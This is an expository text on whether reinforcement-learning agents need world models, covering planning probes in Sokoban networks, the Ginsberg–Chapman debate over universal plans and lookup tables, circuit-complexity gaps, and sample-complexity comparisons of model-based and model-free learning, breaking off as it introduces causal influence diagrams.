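An agent may know a layout without planning a route through it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push may make a puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning from 250 million moves. Its memory is laid out as a grid that matches the board, and it processes the board three times before each move.

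Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on the result. They began with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. The probes predicted far better from the network's activity than from the board alone, so the network had already computed much of this information.

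The predicted moves formed connected routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In several examples, the network started on an obvious route, then switched to another when that route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still searching.

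To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using randomly chosen patterns. The percentages below show how often the agent took the long route to solve the puzzle.

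| Layer altered | Agent's route: plan patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: plan patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans therefore help cause the agent's moves. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct, because it comes mainly from examples of the network revising them. A list of intended moves is also not a model of their consequences.

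Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found part of such a model in the connections of a separately trained network of the same type. Some parts of the network's memory each represent one direction of pushing, and activity there for a given square means that a box on that square will go that way. The connections pass this activity on to the square where the box would end up, which extends the route by one step. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it.

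When the researchers erased what the route-carrying parts of the memory had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other parts reduced it by 10.5%. Making the route-extending connections 1.4 times stronger enabled the network to solve a 40×40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks.

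This agent has and uses a model of how boxes move, even though nobody trained it to predict the next state. The model covers only part of the transition kernel. The network's design probably made the model easier to learn, because the network applies the same connections at every square and so has to learn only once that pushing a box right moves it one square right. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network without a recurrent memory, but they leave open whether model-free agents learn to plan in general.

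Evidence that an agent knows something about its environment doesn't always show that it uses a model. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a model-free agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. The researchers edited game states to add or remove each item and recorded the value the agent's network gave each resulting state. In 95.6% of cases, the state with both items had a higher value than any of the other three combinations. They conclude that the value function contains an implicit world model.

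The test shows that the network responds to the rule about pickaxes, not just to the sight of a diamond. But a correct table of values would also pass, because a diamond the agent can collect is worth more than one it can't. Passing doesn't require the network to predict what happens when the agent swings the pickaxe.

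## How a lookup table grows with goals and environments

In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about how large a table would have to be to list a response to every situation, and whether a robot could store one.

### Universal plans

A classical planner takes one starting state and one goal and produces a sequence of actions. The sequence may be useless if something unexpected happens, such as a baby knocking over the blocks that a robot is stacking. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a plan that starts from the goal alone and gives a reaction for each situation the robot might face. After any such disruption, the robot finds its new situation in the plan and continues. A program builds the plan from descriptions of what each action does, so the robot doesn't need those descriptions while it acts.

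Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that universal plans would usually be too large to store. If a robot has k binary sensors and every combination of readings can occur, its table needs 2^k rows, one for each combination. This is about a million rows for 20 sensors and more than 10^15 for 50.

A circuit can be smaller than the table it replaces, so Ginsberg also counted circuits. Suppose the robot has k sensors and only one yes-or-no decision. Each of the table's 2^k rows can hold either answer, which gives 2^(2^k) possible plans. A circuit of g two-input gates can take at most 16^g × (g+k)^(2g+1) forms, because there are 16 kinds of gate, and each gate input, as well as the final output, can connect to any gate or sensor. Setting the two counts equal shows that a typical plan needs roughly 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and 20 million for 30. This growth is somewhat slower than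 the 2^k Ginsberg states, but it is still exponential.

Settling for roughly correct movements does not help, because the robot still has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to act at all. Ginsberg's hard case was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! (362,880) situations. Nilsson had found a compact plan for this task, but only by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move next. In Ginsberg's view, such sensors supply much of what the plan was supposed to provide.

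Ginsberg objected to the idea of an agent that never needs to work anything out while it acts, but not to preparing for every reasonably likely situation.

### Penguins can make cake

David Chapman, who had helped build Pengi, one of the systems Ginsberg criticised, replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that the counting argument applies only to arbitrary functions. By the same argument, vision would be impossible, since an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have regularities that a small circuit can exploit. Ginsberg had conceded something similar, that a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates and that planning too would be hopeless in a world without regularities.

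Chapman then wrote a program called Blockhead that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies any stack of lettered blocks it sees, and Chapman demonstrated it with 45 blocks. These can be arranged in about 10^56 ways, so a table with a row for each arrangement would have more rows than the Earth has atoms. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a central circuit of 152 gates.

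Blockhead's circuit uses a few *visual markers*, or pointers to places in the image. It moves one marker to the bottom of the stack it has to copy and reads the label there. It sends another marker to a loose block with the same label. If anything is on top of that block, it moves the top item to the table and checks again. Once the block is clear, it adds the block to the copy and moves the first marker up one block. The circuit never represents the blocks it isn't using, so it represents a vast number of arrangements identically. The markers are also a small memory, which a pure table of reactions lacks.

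The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which can find a block with a given label on request. Chapman also gave the visual system direct access to the simulation's data, so it didn't have to process images. Ginsberg's complaint about helpful sensors therefore has some merit here, although Chapman argues that nearly all of the system's visual operations are general and that human vision provides them too.

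Chapman says that Blockhead "doesn't have a world model". It has no explicit one, but its routine for clearing a block works only because moving the top item uncovers the one beneath. Chapman knew this and designed the circuit around it, much as Brooks did with Allen.

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, gave a different defense of universal plans, arguing that storing reactions for whole classes of situations uses more space but lets the robot respond faster. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans of this kind, which store the results of earlier planning for some situations, from plans meant to cover every situation. The counting argument is a serious problem for plans that cover everything, unless the task has regularities and the agent exploits them.

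### How many rows an agent needs

A plain Q-table has a separate entry for every state and action, so it doesn't exploit any regularities. For one goal, the table is still a manageable size. Even with a separate table for reaching each state, the tables together have only as many entries as the full transition kernel, which is 32 in the four-state example.

The numbers change when goals can combine several steps. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, a goal may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. Each sub-goal is a set of state-action pairs, and the agent has to visit one pair in the set. The four-state example has 8 pairs, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible sets. The table below counts the possible goals in this example, ignoring conditions on timing.

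| Goal depth | Single sequences | Choices between two sequences | Choices among any number of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 32,640 | About 10^77 |
| 2 | 65,536 | About 2.1 billion | A number with 19,729 digits |
| 3 | About 16.8 million | About 1.4 × 10^14 | A number with about 5 million digits |

In general, Cifuentes puts the number of goals of depth n on the order of 2^(2^(n|S||A|)), which is doubly exponential in n. If goals have only two alternatives, the number is on the order of 2^(2n|S||A|), which is singly exponential. The kernel has 32 entries regardless of how many goals the agent must achieve.

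Many of these goals are impossible or have the same best actions as other goals, so a table could combine their rows. But the agent would then need to recognise which goals belong together, which takes some computation.

A table could also be small if its designer knew which goals would come up. To estimate one transition probability, Cifuentes needs the agent's answers for only about n goals, each with two alternatives. A list of those answers for every transition would coarsely record the kernel, like the ninety-nine answers about sums of money. An agent that may receive any goal can't limit its table to those goals.

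Composite goals also require the agent to consider the past. If the goal is to visit B and then C, the right action in A depends on whether the agent has already been to B. The theorems allow for this by letting the policy depend on the whole history of states and actions. In the four-state example, there are 9,619 possible ten-step histories starting from A, and about 80 million twenty-step histories. If any action could lead to any state, there would be more than a billion ten-step histories.

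A little memory makes the table much smaller here, as Chapman argued. For a single sequence of n sub-goals, the agent only has to remember how many it has achieved, so the table needs about n+1 rows per state instead of one per history. With w alternative sequences, the agent may have to track its progress on each, which can take up to (n+1)^w rows per state. Remembering progress removes much of the growth due to histories, but the table still needs separate rows for each goal.

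The number of environments an agent must handle multiplies the size of the table again. A maze of nine cells, each open or blocked, has 512 possible layouts, and a maze of a hundred cells has about 10^30. An agent that must cope with any layout needs a table for each one, or a single table that treats the layout as part of the state and has the same total number of rows. The rule for predicting the result of a move is equally short in every layout, which is why Young and colleagues' model-learning agents could cope with an extra wall.

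### When a program is too short to be a table

These counts suggest a way to test whether an agent is only looking up answers. If it handles more situations than its program has room to list, it must be doing something else. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) makes this test precise by calculating the length of the shortest possible table.

Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input and its output, then searches the list for a match. The entries may be in a compressed code. Suppose the table has T cells, counting inputs and outputs separately, and that entry i appears in n_i of them. The best code gives short codewords to common entries, and an entry that fills a share n_i/T of the cells gets a codeword of log₂(T/n_i) bits. The minimum length of the table is then

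L = Σ n_i log₂(T/n_i)

L is T times the entropy of the entries, a measure of how varied they are. If every cell is different, L is T log₂ T. The complete program must be longer, since it also has to decode and search the entries.

Suppose a program is 10,000 bits long, and all the inputs and outputs in a test are different. After 502 correct answers, a table would need 1,004 cells and more than 10,000 bits, so the program can't be a table. It may still compute a different function from the one the tester has in mind, as long as the two agree on those 502 inputs.

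A policy is easier to store because many situations share the same action. With k situations and two equally common actions, the formula gives k(log₂ k + 3) bits. The four-state example has 2.1 billion goals of depth 2 with two alternatives. If the agent may start in any of the four states, a table of first actions alone would take about 39 gigabytes.

The 39-gigabyte figure assumes that the table stores its inputs. A programmer can instead list the actions in a fixed order and calculate each action's position from the input. Each row then takes only one bit, and the table shrinks to about one gigabyte. Q-tables often use this kind of layout, so a program can be shorter than Harwood's bound and still be a table in the ordinary sense.

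One reader of the post raised a related objection, arguing that tables and computation lie on a spectrum. One program might divide the input by some number and look up the remainder, while another might try every possible answer until one passes a check. Harwood accepted that hybrids exist but answered that a true table has an identifiable row for each input. A program that reduces infinitely many inputs to ten remainders has no such rows, and it captures something about the function it computes.

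A second reader doubted that the distinction matters, since a program that computes a function is a very good compression of its table. Harwood replied that two programs can agree on every test and still behave differently elsewhere. A finite table must fail somewhere if it faces more inputs than it has rows, but a program that computes the function will not. The reader agreed but thought it more useful to ask which algorithm a program runs than whether it is a table. The same question applies to world models, because ruling out a table leaves every other kind of program possible.

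### Tables in ever larger environments

We can also rule out a table without knowing the length of the agent's program, by seeing how the agent's success grows as its environments get larger. Success in any one finite environment would not be enough, because a large enough table can come as close as we like to optimal behaviour there.

Suppose the agent is a finite-state machine. It reads the goal, the starting state and the history so far as a string of symbols, and changes its internal state after each symbol. Its final internal state determines its action. A finite table is a special case of such a machine, with an action for each of a finite number of inputs and one default action for all others.

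However large the environment gets, the table's rows cover only a fixed number of combinations of starting state and goal. For every other combination, the agent takes its default action at every step. The agent's total success is the number of combinations for which it succeeds, or the sum of its success probabilities if chance plays a role. This total can exceed that of an agent that always takes the default action by at most the number of combinations the table covers. As environments grow, it therefore increases no faster in the long run than it would without the table.

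An empty grid of n by n cells has n⁴ combinations of start and target. An agent that always moves right reaches the target in only about n³/2 of them. When n is 100, that is 505,000 out of 100 million. An agent that reaches every target in every grid can't be a finite table, because the number of combinations it solves grows faster with n than the number any fixed action solves. This argument doesn't rule out a finite table in a straight corridor, where always moving right already succeeds about half the time.

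If no finite table with a default action can reproduce an agent's behavior, the agent must choose at least two actions for infinitely many inputs each. If it did so for only one action, that action could be the default and a table could list all the exceptions. A machine with finitely many internal states can sort infinitely many inputs only by revisiting some of those states. It must therefore contain at least two *classifying cycles*, one on the way to each action. The cycles count as distinct because they lead to states with different actions, but they may share the same loop. For example, a machine that takes action x after an even number of symbols and y after an odd number alternates between two states.

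This falls far short of a world model. A cycle shows that the machine treats an unlimited number of inputs alike because of a shared feature, which may be as simple as their last symbol. To reach every target in an empty grid, a machine only has to compare the target's coordinates with its own. If the input gives the digits of the two positions in pairs, a few internal states are enough. The cycles in such a machine compare digits and don't predict where a move leads. As with Allen, the effects of its moves are built into its design.

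### Simple rules with complicated values

A kernel or a value function can have a much shorter description than its table, so table sizes can overstate the complexity of both. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare the circuits that compute them. They ask how many gates a circuit needs if its *depth*, the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay constant as the problem grows.

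The paper's introductory example amounts to a row of n lamps. At each step the agent picks two lamps and flips both switches, and it receives a reward whenever it acts with all the lamps off. With 20 lamps there are about a million states and 400 actions, so the Q-table has some 420 million entries, and a full table of the transition kernel is about a million times larger. But a lamp changes only if the action selects it, so a small circuit of constant depth can compute every lamp's next state.

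The values are harder to compute. Flipping two different lamps changes the number of lit lamps by 0 or 2, so an odd number stays odd. The agent can reach the reward only if it starts with an even number of lit lamps. A circuit that computes the optimal values must therefore tell odd from even, a task called *parity*. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that circuits of constant depth can't compute parity unless their size grows faster than any polynomial in n.

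Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a broader family, majority MDPs. The agent moves through a string of bits and can flip the bit at each position to turn the string into a particular target. Each wrong bit adds a step, so the value of the starting state depends on the number of wrong bits, and small constant-depth circuits are bad at counting. A polynomial-size circuit can compute the transition rule, but a constant-depth circuit for Q* must be exponentially large. This gap in circuit size also holds with high probability when a randomly chosen condition determines when the agent's flips take effect.

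Much of this gap comes from the limit on depth. If the depth can grow slowly with the number of lamps, 19 gates that each compare two bits can find the parity of 20 lamps. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) point out that even neural networks with a constant number of layers can represent the optimal values in majority MDPs, and they construct environments with a larger gap.

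One of these environments gives the agent a logical formula and lets it set the variables one at a time. The agent earns 1 if the final settings make the formula true and 0 if they don't, but it can earn 0.5 by giving up at the start. A small circuit of constant depth can compute the environment's rules. But to choose the first action optimally, the agent must know whether any settings make the formula true. This is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves every case. Computing the optimal policy is therefore as hard as computing the optimal values.

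Storing the rules as a compact model saves space, but the agent still has to plan before it acts, and planning may take an impractical amount of time. Schoppers had defended the opposite choice, using more space to store reactions in order to save time.

Feng and Zhong also construct environments in which the rules and the optimal policy are both simple but the values are hard to compute. The lamp example is similar, because turning off any two lit lamps is always a good move, and choosing it doesn't require knowing whether the number of lit lamps is even. Feng and Zhong suggest that, in general, the model is easiest to represent, then the policy, then the value function. But their proofs concern environments designed to show these gaps, and the ordering can be reversed. In the four-state example, the policy "always take x" is shorter to describe than any kernel that includes p.

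Zhu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five simulated robot tasks, including walking and balancing a pole. They trained small neural networks of the same depth and width to predict the next state, the reward and the Q-values along a trained agent's paths. In every task, the relative error was much larger for the Q-values. Part of the difference may come from how they measured it. As in the Reacher experiment, a network would have a small error on the next state even if it predicted almost no change. The target Q-values were also estimates from another algorithm, and any irregularities in them would have made them harder to fit.

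## How much experience a model saves

An agent whose Q-table fits in memory still has to learn the entries, and it can only do that by acting. A model might therefore help the agent learn quickly, even if it doesn't need one to act well. Theorists compare learners by their *sample complexity*, the number of transitions a learner must observe before its values or its policy are, with high probability, within some error ε of the best possible. If learning without a model always took far more experience, we would expect most capable agents to have models, even though an agent with a finished Q-table can act well without one.

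### One task, with a simulator

The simplest comparisons give the learner a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, so the learner doesn't have to explore. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1−γ). This quantity, the *effective horizon*, is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

In 1999, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh compared a version of Q-learning with a learner that estimates the kernel and then plans. They found that both need roughly the same number of transitions, which grows only slightly faster than the number of states. Later work found a difference between the two that depends on the effective horizon.

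*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest known results. A learner that estimates the kernel by counting and then plans needs on the order of |S||A| / ((1−γ)³ε²) transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms. No method can do better in the worst case, which is what "optimal" means in the title *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019). Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* that plain Q-learning needs |S||A| / ((1−γ)⁴ε²). Earlier analyses had only guaranteed a bound with the fifth power of 1/(1−γ). The table gives the transitions needed per state-action pair when ε = 1, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

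| γ | Planning with an estimated kernel | Plain Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 million | 100 million |

These are worst-case figures, and Q-learning can do better in easier environments. The number of states and actions affects both methods in the same way, so the model's advantage here comes entirely from how the two methods scale with the horizon.

### Planning well with a poor model

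The number of transitions per state-action pair in the table doesn't depend on the number of states. Suppose an environment has a million states and any action might lead to any of them. A learner that samples one pair a thousand times sees at most a thousand different next states, so its estimated kernel gives at least 99.9% of the states a probability of 0. That kernel is far less accurate than what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model, but the learner can still plan well with it. Kearns and Singh had already pointed out that their model-based learner needed far fewer transitions than approximating the kernel would take.

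The plan is good because the Bellman equation uses the kernel only to average the values of the next states. The average of N sampled values typically differs from the true average by about 1/√N times their spread, regardless of the number of states. The model therefore only has to get certain averages right, as with value equivalence.

The planner estimates its kernel and computes its values from the same transitions, so errors in the two might reinforce each other. Chen and colleagues rule this out one state at a time. They alter the estimated MDP so that the agent can never leave the chosen state and receives a constant reward there. With the right constant, every state keeps its value, but the altered MDP no longer uses the transitions sampled from the chosen state, so they can influence the values only through the constant. Checking N+1 evenly spaced constants approximates every possible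 constant closely enough, and for each of them the values are independent of those transitions.

### Why plain Q-learning needs more

Q-learning's extra factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the maximum in its target. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 three-quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5, although neither estimate is biased. The Q-learner then copies this overestimate into the entries for earlier states.

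Li and colleagues prove that overestimating the maximum can increase the experience needed by a full factor of the horizon, using an environment with four states and two actions. In one state, both actions earn a reward of 1 and have the same chance of keeping the agent there, about 0.963 when γ is 0.9. The state is worth 7.5 under either action, but random differences between the two table entries keep pushing the maximum too high. With only one action there is no maximum to take, and they show that the experience needed by the same kind of learning then grows with only the third power of the horizon.

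A planner also takes the maximum of noisy estimates, but it first averages all its transitions for each action, so noise affects the maximum less.

*Variance reduction* closes most of the gap. The learner periodically freezes a copy of its table and uses a large batch of transitions to estimate the average target under that copy. For each new transition, it computes the difference between the targets under the current and frozen tables, and adds this difference to the batch average. In the task of reaching C, with p at 0.7, an ordinary target for x in A varies between 0.561 and 1. If the current and frozen tables differ by at most 0.01 in their arrival values, the difference varies by at most 0.02. The learner must store a few extra tables the size of the Q-table, but no kernel.

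Martin Wainwright proved in 2019 that a method of this kind achieves the third power when ε is at most 1. When γ is 0.99, values can be up to 100, so a learner with little data might reasonably accept an error of 5. Chen and colleagues report that no known model-free method is optimal for errors much larger than 1, whereas planning with an estimated kernel is optimal over the whole range. They leave open whether a model-free method could match it without using more memory.

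### The cost of a bad learning rate

A poor learning rate can increase the experience needed by far more than a factor of the horizon. Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem allows a rate of 1/n on the nth try. Even-Dar and Mansour's 2003 guarantee for this rate includes a factor of 2^(1/(1−γ)), which is 1,024 when γ is 0.9 and about 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99.

The learning rate can greatly change how many updates a learner needs, even with one state and one action. Suppose the action always leads back to the same state and earns no reward, so its true value is 0, and the learner's Q-table entry starts at 1. Every target is γ times the current entry, so the nth update, at rate 1/n, multiplies the entry by 1 − (1−γ)/n. When γ is 0.9, the entry takes about 5 billion updates to fall to 0.1. With the rate 1/(1 + (1−γ)n), which Li and colleagues include in their analysis, it takes 90. A planner needs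 to see the transition only once to solve the Bellman equation exactly.

Q-learning's convergence theorem is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do without a model in practice. The later bounds are better evidence because they concern how long learning takes.

### When the agent has to explore

Without a simulator, the agent can observe transitions only from states it reaches. In 2006, Alexander Strehl and colleagues proved that a learner without a model can still explore efficiently. Their *delayed Q-learning* starts every entry at the highest possible value, so that untried actions look attractive. It collects a fixed number of targets for an entry before considering a change, and lowers the entry only if their average is clearly below it. The number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than optimal grows roughly in proportion to |S||A|, the size of the Q-table.

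Jin, Bubeck and Allen-Zhu (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, studied tasks divided into episodes of H steps. They measured *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with always acting optimally. Their agent uses Q-learning but adds a bonus to each target so that it tries actions it knows little about. The bonus for an action shrinks as the agent gains experience of it.

Their learning rate is (H+1)/(H+n), which gives recent targets more weight than 1/n does. When H is 10, the hundredth target gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01. This is useful because early targets depend on poor estimates of later states. Chen and colleagues show that the weight of an error in one target, summed over all later estimates of that entry, is only 1 + 1/H, whereas with a rate of 1/n it would be infinite. With their rate and an H of 10, errors grow by a factor of at most 1.1 for each step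 back, or about 2.6 over the whole episode.

Over T steps, the best version of Q-learning has regret on the order of √(H³|S||A|T), once T is large enough. The lowest regret any method can guarantee is on the order of √(H²|S||A|T), and model-based methods achieve it. Because the Q-learner's regret bound is √H times larger, it needs H times as many episodes to guarantee the same average loss. Later model-free methods eventually match the optimal rate, but according to Chen and colleagues, only after an extremely long initial period.

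In return, the Q-learner needs much less memory. The rules in this setting may differ from step to step, so the Q-learner keeps one Q-table for each of the H steps. A model-based learner instead keeps H kernels, each up to |S| times as large as a Q-table.

### Two definitions of "model-free"

Proving that model-free learners need more experience requires a definition of "model-free". Chen and colleagues follow Strehl and colleagues in using memory as the test. A learner counts as model-free if it needs substantially less memory than the full model would, however much data it has seen. Requiring only that the learner never estimate the kernel isn't enough, because a program might store the same information in another form.

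This definition excludes some learners that most people would call model-free. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a variant of Q-learning called UCB-M-Q, which achieves nearly optimal regret after a fairly short initial period. UCB-M-Q corrects its bias by storing a separate value function for every state, action and step. That takes |S|²|A|H numbers, as many as the H kernels, so UCB-M-Q isn't model-free under this definition. Neither is a Q-learner whose replay buffer grows without limit.

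*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (2018) defines model-free learners differently, by what they can observe. The learner starts with a set of candidate functions, such as the optimal Q-function for each environment it considers possible. It is model-free if it observes a state only through the values these functions assign to it. The paper proves that such learners can need exponentially more experience than a model-based learner in *factored MDPs*, where the state consists of several variables and each variable's next value depends on only a few of the others.

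A lock with 20 switches illustrates how this can happen. The agent sets one switch per step, either left or right. After the last step, each of 20 lamps lights up if its switch is in the correct position. The agent gets a reward of 1 if every lamp is lit. The environment is factored, since each lamp depends on only one switch. A learner that models how the lamps respond can work out the whole code after one episode, because every unlit lamp identifies a switch it should have set the other way.

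Another learner sees only the values of the candidate Q-functions, one for each of the 1,048,576 possible codes. Until the panel lights up, it can learn from these values only how it has set the switches so far. Afterwards, every candidate gives the final state a value of 1 if all the lamps are lit and 0 otherwise. The learner can't tell 19 lit lamps from none, so it has to try one code after another. This takes about half a million episodes on average, and each extra switch doubles the number.

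The size of this gap depends heavily on the definition. If we add one function that counts the lit lamps, the learner can change one switch at a time and find the code in about 20 episodes. If the functions give every state a different set of values, the learner can identify each state and build a model, as any other learner can. An ordinary Q-table has a separate entry for each state, so this result doesn't apply to it.

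The two definitions can also classify the same learner differently. A program that works out the lock's code from the lamps needs only 20 bits to store it, far less than a table of the kernel would take. The program is therefore model-free by the memory test, even though the code was the only part of the dynamics it had to learn, but it isn't model-free by the other definition, because it observes the lamps directly.

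### Linear control

In *linear-quadratic control*, the state is a list of n numbers, such as positions and speeds. The next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and action, plus random noise, and the agent must keep a quadratic cost low. Engineers use this setting to steer machines, and its simplicity lets researchers compare particular algorithms closely.

*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) first compares two ways to estimate the cost of a given policy. The model-based method fits the linear dynamics and calculates the cost from them, while the model-free method, *least-squares temporal difference learning*, fits the value function directly. As the amount of data grows, the model-free method can need at least n times as many transitions to be equally accurate, where n is the dimension of the state.

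Counting unknowns suggests where this factor comes from. With 20 state variables and a fixed policy, the dynamics are a 20×20 matrix with 400 unknown entries. Each transition gives 20 equations, one per variable, so 20 suitable transitions are enough if there is no noise. The value function is a quadratic with only 210 unknown coefficients, but the Bellman equation gives one equation per transition, so learning it takes 210 transitions. A model-based learner uses every number in the next state, while the value learner reduces that state to its value. The learner in the lock example lost the information in the lamps in the same way.

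The paper also compares planning to *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly based on how well it performs. In a simple family of problems, the gap is even larger and grows with the dimensions of the state and the action. These results concern specific algorithms with large amounts of data, so they don't show that every model-free method must learn more slowly.

### Exploring before the reward is known

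All these comparisons involve one task, which the learner knows from the start. A learner that doesn't yet know its task needs more experience, and the amount depends on how many tasks it may have to perform.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides learning into two phases. In the first, the agent explores without rewards. In the second, it receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and has to find a nearly optimal policy using only the transitions it recorded. A Q-learner that starts from zeros and keeps only its table would learn nothing in the first phase, like the simulated version of the unrewarded rats. The transitions that a successful agent carries into the second phase are an explicit model by the definition used for replay buffers.

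Ignoring factors that depend on H, the agent needs on the order of |S|²|A|/ε² episodes to prepare for any reward, while |S||A|/ε² is enough for a single known reward. With 1,000 states, preparing for every reward therefore takes about a thousand times as many episodes.

The extra factor arises because someone who has seen the record can choose a reward that exploits its errors. Suppose an action leads to each of 1,000 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 100 times. If the reward is 1 in exactly the states that appeared in the record and 0 elsewhere, the estimated kernel predicts that the action always earns the reward, but the true probability is at most 10%. For a reward fixed in advance, such as 1 in half of the states and 0 in the rest, the estimate from 100 tries would usually be within about 10 percentage points of the true probability.

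A better analysis of the record can't solve this problem. Suppose each of n next states has a probability of either (1+ε)/n or (1−ε)/n, and the agent doesn't know which. It has to see a state about 1/ε² times to tell, and each state appears only once in about n tries, so the agent needs about n/ε² tries of that action. If it guesses wrong about many of the states, then for some reward those errors add up and lead it to the wrong action. When every action in every state may lead to any of |S| next states, the total is about |S| × |S||A|/ε² tries. Estimating the whole kernel accurately takes roughly as many, but a planner with only one reward can avoid doing that.

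The agent can skip states that it could hardly ever reach, because rewards there make little difference to any policy's value. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) takes a more direct approach, in which the agent explores to reduce the possible error in the Q-values of every policy under every reward. Structure in the environment can also reduce the amount of experience needed. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) considers environments whose transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. The agent explores by treating its uncertainty as a reward, and the number of episodes it needs grows with d³ instead of with the number of states.

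### A limited number of tasks

Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, examine the case between one reward and all possible rewards. The agent explores without a reward, then must find good policies for N tasks using its recorded transitions and sampled rewards for each task. Their method needs at most on the order of log(N) H⁵|S||A|/ε² episodes, and they prove that any method needs at least on the order of log(N) H²|S||A|/ε². The bounds differ in their dependence on H, but both are proportional to log(N), so going from a thousand tasks to a million only doubles the experience required.

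The dependence is this weak because the chance of a seriously misleading sample falls exponentially as the agent collects more data. To be as sure of succeeding at all N tasks as it would be at one, the agent has to make the chance of failure at each task about N times smaller, which takes extra data that grows only with log N.

The same reasoning helps explain the |S|² in the reward-free case. There are 2^|S| ways to place a reward of 1 in some states and 0 in the others, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to |S|. Replacing log N with |S| turns |S||A| log N into |S|²|A|.

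Zhang and colleagues show that if the agent knows the reward functions exactly, the amount of experience it needs has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of tasks, N, because an accurate enough kernel works for all of them. The experience needed has to grow with log N only when the agent must also estimate each task's rewards from samples, since each new task adds another chance of a bad estimate.

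By these rough counts, an agent with 1,000 states would need about 10⁴³⁴ tasks before preparing for all of them took as much experience as preparing for every possible reward. No one would ever choose that many rewards separately, but even the four-state example has more than that many composite goals of depth 2.

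## The theorem on adapting to changed environments

A general agent might handle many tasks in one environment, or keep one task while its environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, studied agents that keep one task. They proved that an agent that performs well under enough changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

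In a conference talk on the paper, Everitt gave the example of a medical assistant that learns from records of symptoms, treatments and the diseases patients turned out to have. In these records, people take painkillers when they feel ill. Then the assistant gets a new user who takes painkillers every day for recurring headaches. For this user, taking a painkiller isn't a sign of a new illness, and the painkillers may hide symptoms. To give good advice, the assistant needs to know how symptoms, treatments and diseases affect one another, not just which ones tend to occur together.

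### Causal models and interventions

A *Bayesian network* consists of variables, arrows between them that never form a loop, and a probability table for each variable. The table gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of values of its *parents*, the variables with arrows pointing to it.

The network is *causal* if it also predicts the results of *interventions*, which are changes someone makes from outside. To predict the effect of setting a variable to a fixed value, we replace that variable's table with the value and leave the other tables unchanged. In a causal network of the medical example, giving everyone a painkiller changes their symptoms but not how many have the disease.

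A *causal influence diagram* adds two nodes to the network. The decision node is the agent's choice, and the arrows into it come from the variables the agent observes. The utility node is a number the agent tries to maximize, such as 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. A variable is *upstream* of utility if a chain of arrows leads from it to the utility node. Everything the agent observes is upstream, because observations affect the decision and the decision affects utility.

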